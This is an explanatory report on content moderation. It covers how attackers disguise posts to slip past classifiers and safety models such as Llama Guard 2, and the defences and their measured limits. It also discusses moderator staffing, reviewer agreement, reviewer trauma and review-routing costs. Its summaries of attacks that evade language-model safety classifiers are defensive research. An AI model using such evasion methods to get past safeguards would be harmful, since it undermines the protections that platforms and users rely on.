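Panels are less help when people disagree about how a rule applies. In a study by Majumdar and colleagues, two of the researchers compared the decisions of two models that had labelled the same posts differently. Where one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the two researchers agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found that moderators on 24 Reddit forums disputed about one case in seven, and that language models did worse on these cases than on the rest. But the study treated the last moderator's action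 as correct, and the last moderator to review a post is not necessarily right. More labels would show how divided people are over such a post, but not which side is right.

A fair comparison would have human reviewers and the model judge the same posts separately, then have policy experts assess the posts without knowing who made each decision. The experts would need to see a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, because errors shared by the reviewers and the model would otherwise be counted as correct decisions.

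## Making classifiers harder to evade

Defences against disguised posts range from cleaning up the text to retraining the whole classifier. The best way to test a defence is to try new attacks on the repaired classifier, because an attacker who finds one disguise blocked will try another. Some published tests only replay the attacks the defence was built to stop, so they show how well it works only until attackers respond.

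### Cleaning up the text

The easiest defence is to restore disguised text to a standard form before the classifier processes it, which does not require retraining the classifier. Software replaces look-alike symbols with ordinary letters, deletes invisible characters and closes up odd spacing.

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tested this on a Polish safety classifier, using 520 harmful prompts and six kinds of alteration. On average, the alterations changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions without cleaning and 3.0% with it. In the hardest test, which combined several alterations, 7.8% of predictions changed even with cleaning. The researchers wrote both the alterations and the software that reversed them, and they acknowledge that the result does not extend to an attacker who adapts. Because every prompt was harmful, the test could not show whether cleaning causes false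 positives.

Reversing look-alike character substitutions can increase false positives, at least in detectors of AI-written text, which face some of the same disguises as moderation classifiers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared a short, hand-picked table of look-alike characters with the full list from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital text. The full list reversed 98% of the substitutions, and the short table reversed 62%. But the full list also altered 15% of undisguised documents, compared with 3% for the short table. It made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing as AI-written, while the short table did not have this effect on any of them.

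*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that cleaning text helps when the detector is in use but hurts when applied to the training data, because it removes the altered examples the detector could have learned from.

A table of character replacements can't correct a misspelling that is also an ordinary word. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) trained a network to guess the intended word from the misspelled word's letters and the words around it. Ordinary text cleaning has no effect on code words, synonyms and paraphrases, because they contain no misspellings.

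### Reading text as it appears on screen

Software can also render the text as an image, as a reader would see it. Character recognition then converts the image back into text for the classifier, or a model classifies the image directly. Invisible characters disappear, and a look-alike symbol is treated as the character it resembles. This method takes more computing than cleaning the text and adds reading errors.

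*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models on Chinese posts with altered characters. People identified the original characters 99% of the time. The models did much worse, and giving them pictures instead of text helped with only one of two kinds of alteration. When characters were replaced with look-alike symbols from other scripts, the models kept 76.2% of their originally correct decisions with text and 80.7% with pictures. When characters were split into their parts, pictures lowered the figure from 83.6% to 78.1%. Only ten of the twelve models could take pictures, so part of these differences may come from comparing different sets of models.

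Warning the models that a post might be disguised improved performance by less than two points. The disguises also raised the false-positive rate by 4.7 points across all the tests. Wang and colleagues advise platforms not to treat odd-looking writing as harmful in itself, because dialect and playful typography look odd too.

Small visible marks that readers ignore can defeat classifiers protected by character recognition. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) used such marks to cut the accuracy of a toxicity classifier with this protection from 87.6% to 31.8%.

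### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for attacks by including them in its training. Mądry and colleagues, whose definition of an attack appeared in the section on images, put that definition inside the training objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's search for the most damaging permitted change to each example. E is the average over the training examples, and the outer part adjusts the classifier's weights θ to make that average as small as possible. This minimizes the loss on the worst version of each example, rather than on the original as ordinary training does. The search has to run again whenever the weights change, so a ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation.

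Researchers can't alter a word by adding a small number to it, so they usually run an attack program and add its output to the training data. The classifier then learns about the alterations this program can produce, which may not be the ones users invent.

Kurita and colleagues disguised words in toxic comments and added harmless words, which lowered the recall of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, from 91% to 60%. Training the classifier on similarly altered comments raised its recall to 77% but made it slightly worse on ordinary comments. The researchers note that this method requires knowing the attack in advance.

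Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, ran the more demanding test of attacking their classifier again after retraining it. The classifier sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and harmless. Retraining on examples from the same attack reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 11%. The average share of a tweet's words that the attack changed rose from 19% to 33%, which makes the changes easier for readers to notice.

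Training the classifier on five other attacks worked even better, cutting the success rate of an attack it had not been trained on to 6%. But average recall on ordinary tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.64, whereas training on the single attack had not lowered it. Most platforms would be worse off with the broader training, because it adds five points of protection only on disguised tweets and loses seven points of recall on all the rest.

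### Switching off an attention head

Retraining might be unnecessary if an attack depends on one small part of the network. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for attention heads that make classifiers easier to mislead. An attention head is a component that determines, for each token, which other tokens influence how the network represents it.

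Researchers trained BERT and a similar network, RoBERTa, on two datasets: Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains machine-written statements about minority groups. With full access to each classifier, they altered texts to fool it and kept only those it misjudged, so its accuracy on this set began close to zero. They then switched off each network's 144 attention heads one at a time and measured the change in accuracy.

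Switching off one attention head restored 70.4 percentage points of accuracy under attack for RoBERTa on Jigsaw. For Llama Guard 2, a much larger safety model from Meta with 1,024 heads, switching off the best single head restored 37.3 points on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that the change lowers accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points, but that figure holds only for the Jigsaw classifiers. The loss on ToxiGen was 0.7 to 1.0 points, and the researchers did not measure it for Llama Guard 2.

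The 0.6-point drop also understates how serious the loss was. Only 7.9% of the ordinary Jigsaw comments were toxic, so a classifier could miss many more of them with little effect on its accuracy. When the researchers raised the toxic share to 90%, switching off two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 36.9 points. The trend across their five mixtures implies that it missed about 41 more of every 100 undisguised toxic comments than it did with both heads on.

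The benefit instead fell from 87.1 points when 10% of the altered comments were toxic to 9.9 points when 90% were, which implies almost no benefit for disguised toxic comments. Nearly all of it came from harmless comments that the attack had altered to look toxic. So on Jigsaw the repair mostly made the classifier flag fewer comments, whereas a platform troubled by evasion needs to catch more toxic ones. RoBERTa's results on ToxiGen are more encouraging, because the benefit there grew from 27.3 to 38.4 points as the toxic share rose.

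Furniturewala and Zubiaga also compared their repair with two kinds of retraining. These are RoBERTa's accuracies:

| | Jigsaw, ordinary | Jigsaw, altered | ToxiGen, ordinary | ToxiGen, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 94.5% | 0.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Two heads switched off | 93.9% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 29.8% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 38.7% |
| Data augmentation | 83.6% | 59.1% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

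Adversarial training here meant disturbing the network's numerical representation of the words, and data augmentation meant adding one altered text for every three ordinary ones. Augmentation did best on ToxiGen, with no loss in performance there, but it lowered performance on Jigsaw by almost 11 points. The researchers' explanation is that the Jigsaw classifiers relied heavily on a single head, while the ToxiGen classifiers relied on many and could accommodate the new examples. The adversarial-training result on Jigsaw is fragile because it comes from the first pass through the training data, and after the second pass accuracy on altered comments was 12.4%.

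The study does not report a new attack on the repaired classifiers, so it is unclear whether the gain would survive an attacker who adapts. The repair worked equally well on altered texts that were not used to choose the head, but those texts also came from an attack on the unrepaired network. The Llama Guard 2 experiments suggest how much testing with attacks made against a different model can understate a classifier's vulnerability. Texts altered to mislead the smaller classifiers misled Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time, while an attack aimed directly at it succeeded 80% of the time. An attacker with access to a repaired classifier could search for alterations that work through its remaining heads, and nothing in the results suggests that the search would fail.

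### People who look for new failures

People can find weaknesses that no attack program covers. In dynamic data collection, annotators write posts that they expect a classifier to misjudge and immediately see whether it does. Other annotators check the labels, and the researchers retrain the classifier on the new posts before the next round.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, did this for hate speech with 20 trained annotators over four months. They collected about 41,000 entries, both hateful and harmless. The share of entries that misled the classifier fell and then levelled off:

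| Round | Entries that misled the classifier |
|---|---:|
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 34.3% |
| 3 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 27.7% |

The annotators became more skilful over time, so these rates may understate the improvement. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of test cases for known weaknesses, rose from 60% to 95%. That rise overstates the improvement, because from the second round the annotators had a list of weaknesses to target, many of which HateCheck also tests.

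The error rate seems to fall because the model is updated, rather than because annotators run out of ideas. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) included a control for this, in a task unrelated to moderation. Over 20 rounds, people misled a regularly updated model less and less often, while their success rate against a model that never changed stayed roughly constant.

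Even after four rounds, people trying to mislead the hate-speech classifier succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The work is also slow, and a platform must repeat it for each language. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) reduced the effort needed for German in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*. They ran their classifier on a million newspaper sentences, assuming that newspapers print very little hate speech. It flagged 8,056, and of the 3,227 that annotators checked, all but about 50 were false positives. After training on all four rounds of new data, the classifier's F1 score rose by 18 to 20 points on difficult test sets but dropped slightly on ordinary posts from the web.

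### Combining unlike models

Two classifiers with different weaknesses are harder to evade than either alone. Suppose each misses 40% of disguised posts and the platform flags whatever either one flags. Only 16% of disguised posts get past both if their misses are independent, but the second classifier catches nothing new if both miss the same posts. Adding a classifier can also increase false positives. On the imaginary platform from the first section, a second classifier that wrongly flags another 0.5% of permitted posts would raise false positives from 5 million a day to nearly 10 million.

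Kurita and colleagues found that BERT handled added harmless words better, while their own word-guessing network was better at handling disguised words. After training on altered examples, BERT had a recall of 77% on attacked comments and the network had 73%. Averaging the two models' scores raised recall to 80%. It also gave a slightly better F1 score than either model alone, so the extra recall did not come simply from flagging more comments.

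Górski and colleagues averaged two versions of the same Polish network, which raised one F1 score on their main test set only from 0.929 to 0.933. On four outside test sets, the pair matched the main version on three and did worse on the fourth. Models with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes.

### Guarantees for a bounded change

All these defences leave open the possibility of an attack that nobody has tried. A mathematical guarantee rules out every attack within a stated limit. One common method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and goes by the majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies gets the majority result, no change smaller than this can reverse the result:

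R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. In practice the software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of 0.25 and a 99% majority, R is about 0.58. A recolouring that shifts each of 150,000 pixel values by 0.1 has a size of about 39, or 67 times R. The guarantee therefore covers invisible changes but not the simple colour changes that got pictures past commercial services. More noise would increase R but make the pictures harder to classify.

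For text, the limit on changes can be a list of permitted substitutes for each word. A 20-word post with five substitutes for each word has about 3.7 quadrillion versions, too many to test. But if a classifier scores a post by adding up a weight for each word, software can add up the lowest weight available at each position. If that total is still above the threshold, no combination of the listed substitutes evades the classifier. Neural networks require more complicated bounds on the lowest score, and these are often too loose to prove anything about long texts.

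Paraphrase rarely fits inside any such limit, because it changes the number and order of the words, and nobody can list all the ways of saying something. There is also no reliable way to measure how far apart two sentences are in meaning. Counting changed words doesn't work, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a good paraphrase can preserve it while changing every word. A limit loose enough to include every paraphrase of a threat would also include harmless sentences, and a classifier guaranteed to flag everything within that limit would have to flag them too.

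A guarantee also means only that the decision will stay the same, not that it is right. For example, the certified hash that matched every pair of unrelated pictures was extremely stable, even though those matches were wrong.

### Signals from the account

Disguising a post doesn't disguise the account that posted it, so platforms can check how old the account is, how fast it posts, whether it shares a device or network address with banned accounts, and whether hundreds of accounts are posting the same link within minutes. Attackers can get around these checks by buying old accounts or posting slowly, but this costs money and limits how many people they reach.

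Such signals help because they pick out groups of posts with a higher base rate. Among accounts whose posts break the rule ten times as often as average, the classifier in the first section would have a precision of 65% instead of 15%.

Used alone, the signals can produce many false positives. Suppose 5% of a million new accounts exist to send spam, and a certain posting pattern fits 60% of the spammers and 4% of everyone else. The pattern picks out 30,000 spammers and 38,000 honest users. Many of the honest users will have something in common, such as being newcomers, sharing a connection in a hostel or university, posting a petition on the same day as fellow campaigners, or hiding their location from a repressive government. If a platform lowers the removal threshold for accounts that fit the pattern, it will remove posts from these users that it would have accepted from anyone else.

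If anti-fraud measures caused the bans in the Twitch audit, account signals stopped senders whose messages mostly got past the text filter, but those senders were researchers whose posts no viewer could see. Account signals also do little against a hateful post from someone who has used the same account normally for ten years.

### Secrecy and the duty to explain

Attackers learn from the feedback a platform gives them. The attacks in *HateBench* succeeded far less often when attackers could submit each text to the real classifier only once. Platforms can make probing harder by keeping scores private, limiting how fast accounts can post and suspending accounts that appear to be testing the system. A platform that runs an openly downloadable model loses much of this protection, because attackers can practise on their own copy.

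Platforms could go further and conceal their decisions, for example by demoting posts without notice or by removing them days later in batches. But delay leaves harmful posts up for longer, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons for demotion as well as removal. The Act's exemption for deceptive high-volume commercial content lets platforms withhold that statement from many spammers, but not from someone who posts disguised hate.

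The conflict is limited because the law does not require platforms to disclose scores, thresholds or the features that a classifier relies on. A user who is told "This post calls for violence against a religious group" knows which rule to contest, while an attacker learns little about the software from that explanation. If the platform names the phrase that triggered the removal, an attacker learns what to disguise next.

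But an honest user may need to know that phrase. A health educator who learns only that a post broke the rule on sexual content can't tell whether the problem was the topic, the picture or one word. Users who have to guess may avoid whole subjects, as some who believe in secret lists of banned words already do. They also can't point out that the software misread a word, so the platform loses a chance to find its false positives.

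Honest users seldom need many explanations of moderation decisions, but an attacker with a hundred accounts can collect hundreds. A platform can therefore tell everyone the rule and the reason, and give details about particular words only on appeal, where a person can judge who is asking ("Deciding which posts a person reviews"). Outside auditors could examine the thresholds and account signals in confidence. A wrongly accused user would still have to appeal to find out what the software had flagged.

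## What human reviewers get right and wrong

A reviewer on a large platform works through a queue of posts, deciding whether each one breaks a rule and, if so, which rule. Some reviewers have tools that highlight slurs or define particular words, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

*CoPE* (2025) describes the rules for these frontline reviewers as "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to personal judgement, so that different people decide the same way. The rules get longer as policy teams add exceptions. They often specify when reviewers should escalate a post to someone with more time or expertise. Escalation teams can consider a rule's purpose, but they work slowly and see only a tiny fraction of cases.

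Platforms publish little about how long a decision takes. Tonneau and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates that a reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Reading Meta's 26,000 words of policy at 240 words a minute would take nearly two hours, so reviewers must work largely from memory. Meta's median time to act on a user's notice of illegal content was 9.2 hours in early 2025, but that includes the time the notice spent waiting.

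Outside companies do much of the work. Meta uses them to cover time zones and more than 80 languages. At X, both employees and contractors review posts, and the quality-control team belongs to the contractor, which has an interest in good results. X's auditors recheck decisions and arrange more training where they find mistakes. Reviewers also discuss recent cases in calibration sessions. Turnover makes constant training necessary, and about a third of X's moderators had been in their current role for less than a year.

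General reviewers handle most posts, and specialists take areas such as child safety, terrorism and defamation. At X, a reviewer checks a reported post against the company's rules and then against local law. If the post is not clearly illegal, the reviewer can ask for a second or third opinion, and the case can go to policy or legal specialists and finally to the company's lawyers.

### How many reviewers there are

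The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation teams, including the languages their moderators know, at least every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026.

Meta reported about 5,900 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from about 7,700 in its previous report, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. TikTok reported 3,738, which Social Media Today compares with 6,354 in October 2024. (The section "What happened when platforms relied more on automation" covers the cuts.) X listed 1,275 moderators worldwide in a report that covered April to September and predated the common format.

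The moderator totals that platforms report are hard to compare. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports for the second half of 2025 and found that platforms may count a moderator once for each language. X reported slightly more English-proficient moderators than moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 people who work on content in any language but did not explain what they do.

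Meta's report for January to June 2025 gives these numbers for Facebook and Instagram together:

| Language | Reviewers | Language | Reviewers | Language | Reviewers |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| Bulgarian | 60 | French | 606 | Maltese | 1 |
| Croatian | 56 | German | 635 | Polish | 135 |
| Czech | 87 | Greek | 42 | Portuguese | 2,154 |
| Danish | 23 | Hungarian | 56 | Romanian | 84 |
| Dutch | 111 | Irish | 0 | Slovak | 69 |
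| English | 310 | Italian | 343 | Slovenian | 13 |
| Estonian | 3 | Latvian | 3 | Spanish | 3,045 |
| Finnish | 22 | Lithuanian | 11 | Swedish | 63 |

Another 4,600 or so reviewers worldwide handle material that needs no particular language, such as nudity. The Spanish and Portuguese teams make up about two thirds of the total in the table, but they also cover content from outside Europe. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that both languages have far fewer moderators per unit of content than English does.

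The number of reviewers relative to users also varies widely among languages spoken mostly within Europe. Meta had about 17 German-speaking reviewers per million Facebook users in Germany and Austria, but only five or six Polish-speaking reviewers per million in Poland.

Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock in a language takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. Meta had too few reviewers to do this in Estonian, Latvian, Maltese or Irish. It had only one Maltese reviewer, so no other Maltese reviewer could check that person's decisions. X lists no reviewers for 12 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Swedish and Romanian, even as a secondary language.

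### Measuring agreement

There is often no independent record of the right answer, so researchers commonly test reviewers by having two or more judge the same posts. The simplest measure is the share of posts on which they agree, but this can be misleading when most posts are permitted, because two reviewers who approved everything without looking would agree every time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

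κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 1,000 posts:

| | B removes | B keeps | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A removes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A keeps | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 900 of the 1,000 posts, or 90%. But if each removed 10% of the posts at random, they would still agree on about 82%, with both removing 1% and both keeping 81%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This reflects users' experience better than the 90% figure does, because B would have kept half of the posts that A removed.

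If each reviewer instead removed half the posts and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa thus depends on how common violations are in the queue, so different values for two queues do not prove that the reviewers differ in skill.

### Slips and real disagreements

*Venire* (2024) found only two studies that tried to measure how often moderators disagree with one another, both with moderators of large Reddit forums. Moderators disagreed 23% of the time in a study of 222 comments and 13% of the time in a study of 134. In the first study, their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.46, using a version of kappa for more than two people. Moderators' answers differed from what had actually happened to the comments on Reddit 26% and 28% of the time in the two studies. Some of that gap may come from comments that no moderator had looked at.

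Reddit's moderators are volunteers, and paid reviewers with detailed rules may be more consistent. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) rechecked 500 comments that trained policy raters had labelled. At most 2% of the comments the raters had flagged under any policy seemed to be permitted, while 8% of those they had cleared seemed to break a rule.

An error rate of 8% among cleared comments can mean many missed violations. If raters flagged 100 comments in a queue of 1,000 and cleared the other 900, these rates would mean about two false positives and 72 false negatives, for a recall of only 58%. Actual recall is probably higher, because the researchers who rechecked the comments were not trained raters and couldn't see the surrounding conversation, as the raters could. Many of the cleared comments were offensive without necessarily breaking a rule.

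Two reviewers may disagree because one made a mistake, such as misreading a word or pressing the wrong key, or because the rule allows both answers. Reviewers usually correct such mistakes when they look again, and training or a second check reduces them. If the rule is ambiguous, careful reviewers will keep disagreeing until somebody rewrites it or decides what it means.

Unclear rules are a likelier explanation than accidental mistakes for much of the disagreement among Reddit's moderators. Two people who each make mistakes on about 3% of cases, roughly the error rate of Zefr's reviewers, will disagree on about 6% if their mistakes are independent. For mistakes alone to explain the disagreement on Reddit, each moderator would have to make them on about 7% of comments in one study and 13% in the other, which is possible for volunteers.

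The types of cases that moderators dispute also suggest that disagreements aren't just slips. Alipour and colleagues studied five years of logs, with 4.3 million entries, and found that disputes often involved trolling or brigading (a coordinated group descending on a forum), where the user's intent is hard to read. Slips would presumably be spread more evenly across types of cases. The logs show a dispute only if a second moderator acts on the same case, so they miss all other disagreements.

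Some posts remain ambiguous even when people have plenty of time to review them. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two researchers judged the language models' conflicting decisions about Bluesky posts, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). The researchers were not professional moderators, and these posts were harder than average. Tonneau and colleagues' trained annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, and agreed most on the most extreme hate.

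A quality audit can mistake an unclear rule for a reviewer's error. If an auditor marks a reviewer wrong for a reasonable reading of an unclear rule, the reviewer learns the auditor's reading and the rule stays unclear. X also uses its audits to look for defects in the rules, which is a better response to repeated disagreement. Calibration sessions make reviewers more consistent, but if the trainer has misunderstood a rule, everyone may learn the same mistake.

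### What people notice and what they miss

People are good at recognizing disguised content, as they did in the test of altered Chinese characters. They can also use knowledge that isn't in the policy or the training data, such as what a local politician's nickname means or why a picture of a particular building is a threat this week.

Platforms use human reviewers when events move quickly. X sends its reviewers updates on current events and has people search for violations during elections. Its investigators can also combine posts with information from outside the platform to uncover coordinated campaigns. Meta reassigns reviewers to a country in crisis, though this works only if enough of them know the language. Language models have reduced people's advantage in adapting quickly to new events, but a person still has to notice what has changed.

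A reviewer who lacks the language or local knowledge has little of this advantage. A machine translation may give the literal meaning of a coded insult without showing that it is an insult. Posts from a small country may refer to events the reviewer has never heard of.

Speed and fatigue probably cause errors too, but outsiders can't easily measure their effect because platforms seldom publish their speed targets or reviewers' error rates over a shift. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* cites research by Sarah Roberts linking reviewers' factory-like routine to burnout. A hurried reviewer may also be more likely to accept the software's recommendation (see "Deciding which posts a person reviews").

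### Psychological harm

Some reviewers spend their days looking at child abuse, killings and self-harm. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* is one of the better surveys of the effects. It repeated an earlier study with moderators at a single company. About 80% of those invited took part, so the results probably represent the moderators working there at the time.

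The survey measured distress with the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire. In both studies, between a third and a half of moderators had scores suggesting clinical depression, and between a quarter and a third scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17.2% of students in another study. Moderators who saw distressing material every day reported more distress than those who saw it less often, and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Exposure to distressing material was not significantly associated with general wellbeing.

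The link between exposure and distress is the most persuasive result, because low pay or night shifts would not by themselves produce it. It doesn't prove that the material caused the distress, since the people with daily exposure may have differed in other ways. The figures could also be too low, since the survey didn't include moderators who had already left, perhaps because of the work. Questionnaire scores are not diagnoses, but doctors have diagnosed severe cases, including a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder described in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024).

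Meta's contracts require outside companies to provide reviewers with psychological support, including individual and group sessions and help at any hour. X's reviewers must attend sessions on resilience and trauma. The evidence that such measures work is much more limited than the evidence that the job harms reviewers.

A platform can also blur images or show them in grey until the reviewer asks for more detail. This spares reviewers only if they can decide without seeing the original. A blurred outline may be enough to recognize nudity, but usually not to tell whether an injury is real or how old someone is. Blurring could therefore reduce distress but increase errors, so a useful trial would have to measure both.

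### Whether automation spares reviewers

The harm to reviewers is a strong argument for automation. Matching software and classifiers can remove many abusive images without anyone having to look at them. Meta's figures for posts removed from Facebook in the EU between January and June 2025 give an idea of the scale:

| | All removals | Automated | Not automated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 77% | 87,248 |
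| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 68% | 46,963 |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 44% | 14,709 |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 62,102 |
| All categories | 23,800,120 | 81% | 4,460,439 |

In the first three categories, which probably include much of the most distressing material, software removed about 402,000 of 551,000 posts. Without it, people would have had to look at many more of these posts or leave them up.

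But software removes harmless nuisances even more thoroughly. The same three categories make up 2.3% of all removals and 3.3% of those that were not automated, so this material's share is over 40% higher among the removals left to people. If a platform cuts its staff in line with the remaining work, the smaller group of reviewers who stay will each see disturbing posts more often. To prevent this, the platform would have to limit the time each person spends on the worst queues, which means keeping more reviewers than the number of posts alone would require.

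This calculation can't show whether reviewers feel worse. It covers only removals, while reviewers also see distressing posts that they leave up, such as news footage of a war. It also treats every post in a category as equally disturbing. But daily exposure is associated with greater distress, so the remaining reviewers may not be better off even if people review fewer disturbing posts in total.

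### What a review costs

Platforms rarely publish what they spend on each decision. Zefr's figure of 65 cents for up to a minute of video is one of the few documented.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated the cost of reviewing tweets from an assumed wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power. At 100 tweets an hour, each review costs 20 cents, or 60 cents per tweet with the three reviewers they assumed. On the imaginary platform from the first section, having one person review each of the 5.9 million posts flagged daily would cost about $1.2 million a day, compared with about $70,000 for the language model.

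They then simulated a system in which people review the tweets ranked most urgent based on a classifier and early engagement. For German, preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets would cost about $21 million a year (plausible range $8 million to $30 million). For English, it would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's global revenue, and for all eight languages together, 7.9%. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a comparable result, partly because the classifier is worse at identifying hateful tweets in Arabic.

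Tonneau and colleagues consider their cost estimates high because platforms probably use fewer than three reviewers per post. However, the estimates include only wages, not management, training or psychological support, and they cover only one kind of violation. In the simulation, Twitter's reported staffing prevented an average of only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with published staff numbers.

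## Deciding which posts a person reviews

Because reviewers are few and expensive, a platform has to choose which posts they review. It can leave a post up, remove it automatically or send it to a reviewer. The best choice depends on how likely the post is to break a rule and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Two thresholds from three costs

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule. M is the harm of a miss, W is the harm of a wrong removal and r is the cost of a review. If reviewers never make mistakes, the three choices have these expected costs:

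- Leaving the post up: p × M
- Removing it: (1 − p) × W
- Sending it to a reviewer: r

Reviewing a post has a lower expected loss than leaving it up when p, the probability that it breaks the rules, is above r / M, and a lower expected loss than removing it when p is below 1 − r / W. Suppose the loss is M = 50 for a miss, W = 20 for a wrong removal and r = 1 for a review. People should then review every post with p between 0.02 and 0.95. For a post with p = 0.3, the expected loss is 15 for leaving it up and 14 for removing it, so review reduces the expected loss by 13 compared with removal.

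Reviewers do make mistakes, as "What human reviewers get right and wrong" describes. If they misjudge a share e of posts of either kind, a review costs:

r + e × (p × M + (1 − p) × W)

With e at 10%, this comes to 3 + 3p, and the range of p in which review is the best choice shrinks to about 0.06 to 0.74. For 100 posts with p = 0.8, automatic removal takes down 20 permitted posts, at a cost of 400. Reviewers would leave up 18 of these, but they would also wrongly clear 8 of the 80 that break the rule. Those 8 misses cost 400, more than the 360 saved by leaving up the 18 permitted posts, and the platform must also pay for 100 reviews.

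A shortage of staff narrows the range too, because reviewing one post takes time from another. The value of r then includes the harm that the other review would have prevented. If this raises r to 10, error-free reviewers should see only posts with p between 0.2 and 0.5. A post with p = 0.15, the average for flagged posts on the imaginary platform from the first section, is worth reviewing at the original value of r but not at 10. Once r passes about 14.3, no post is worth reviewing, and the platform should remove everything with p above 2/7, or about 0.29.

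Choosing M and W is as much a moral decision as a business one. Their values also differ from post to post, because a missed threat does more harm than missed spam. One pair of thresholds therefore can't suit every rule.

### Whether a score is a probability

The calculation needs p, but a classifier's score may not be a true probability. A classifier is calibrated if about 30% of the posts it scores at 0.3 really break the rule, about 80% of those it scores at 0.8, and so on. To measure how far it falls short, researchers sort posts into groups with similar scores and compute:

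Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of posts) × |average score − share that break the rule|

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from news sites, each rated by several people. When the model put the chance that a comment was toxic at 97%, only 49% of raters on average called it toxic. If the true probability is 49%, the expected loss from removing the comment is 10.2 instead of the 0.6 implied by the model's estimate, so the platform removes a comment that it should have sent to a person.

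The standard fix is temperature scaling, which *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes as dividing the model's raw outputs by a single number fitted on separate data. If a classifier's raw output for a post is 3, the usual S-shaped function converts it to a score of 0.953, and a platform with an upper threshold of 0.95 removes the post. Dividing the output by 2 first gives a score of 0.82, and the post goes to a reviewer. Scaling keeps the posts in the same order and changes only which of them cross a threshold.

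Recalibration doesn't always fix the problem. On a natural mix of comments, a more flexible correction cut the error of Yadav's model from 0.33 to 0.13, which is still large. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared three calibration methods on language models that screen chatbot conversations. One method worked best on users' messages, and another worked best on the chatbot's replies.

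Like precision, calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the posts break the rule. On a platform where only 0.1% do, a post that it scores at 0.95 has about a 1.9% chance of breaking the rule, assuming that violating posts look the same in both places and so do non-violating posts. A platform that took the score at face value would come close to removing the post, when it should leave the post up without a review.

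The meaning of p is less clear when people disagree. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* cites an argument that expected calibration error is unsound then because it treats the majority's label as the right answer. Yadav uses the share of raters who called a comment toxic, and acknowledges that an even split reflects a dispute over values, not a 50% chance of an objective mistake.

### Which doubts are worth a review

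In selective classification, a classifier hands over the cases it is most likely to get wrong. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, tested it on moderation data. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and simulated a reviewer who was never wrong but could check only 0.1% to 20% of comments. One strategy sent the reviewer the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The other sent those with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The result depends on how often a review changes anything:

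Accuracy with review = accuracy alone + share reviewed × share of reviews that correct a mistake

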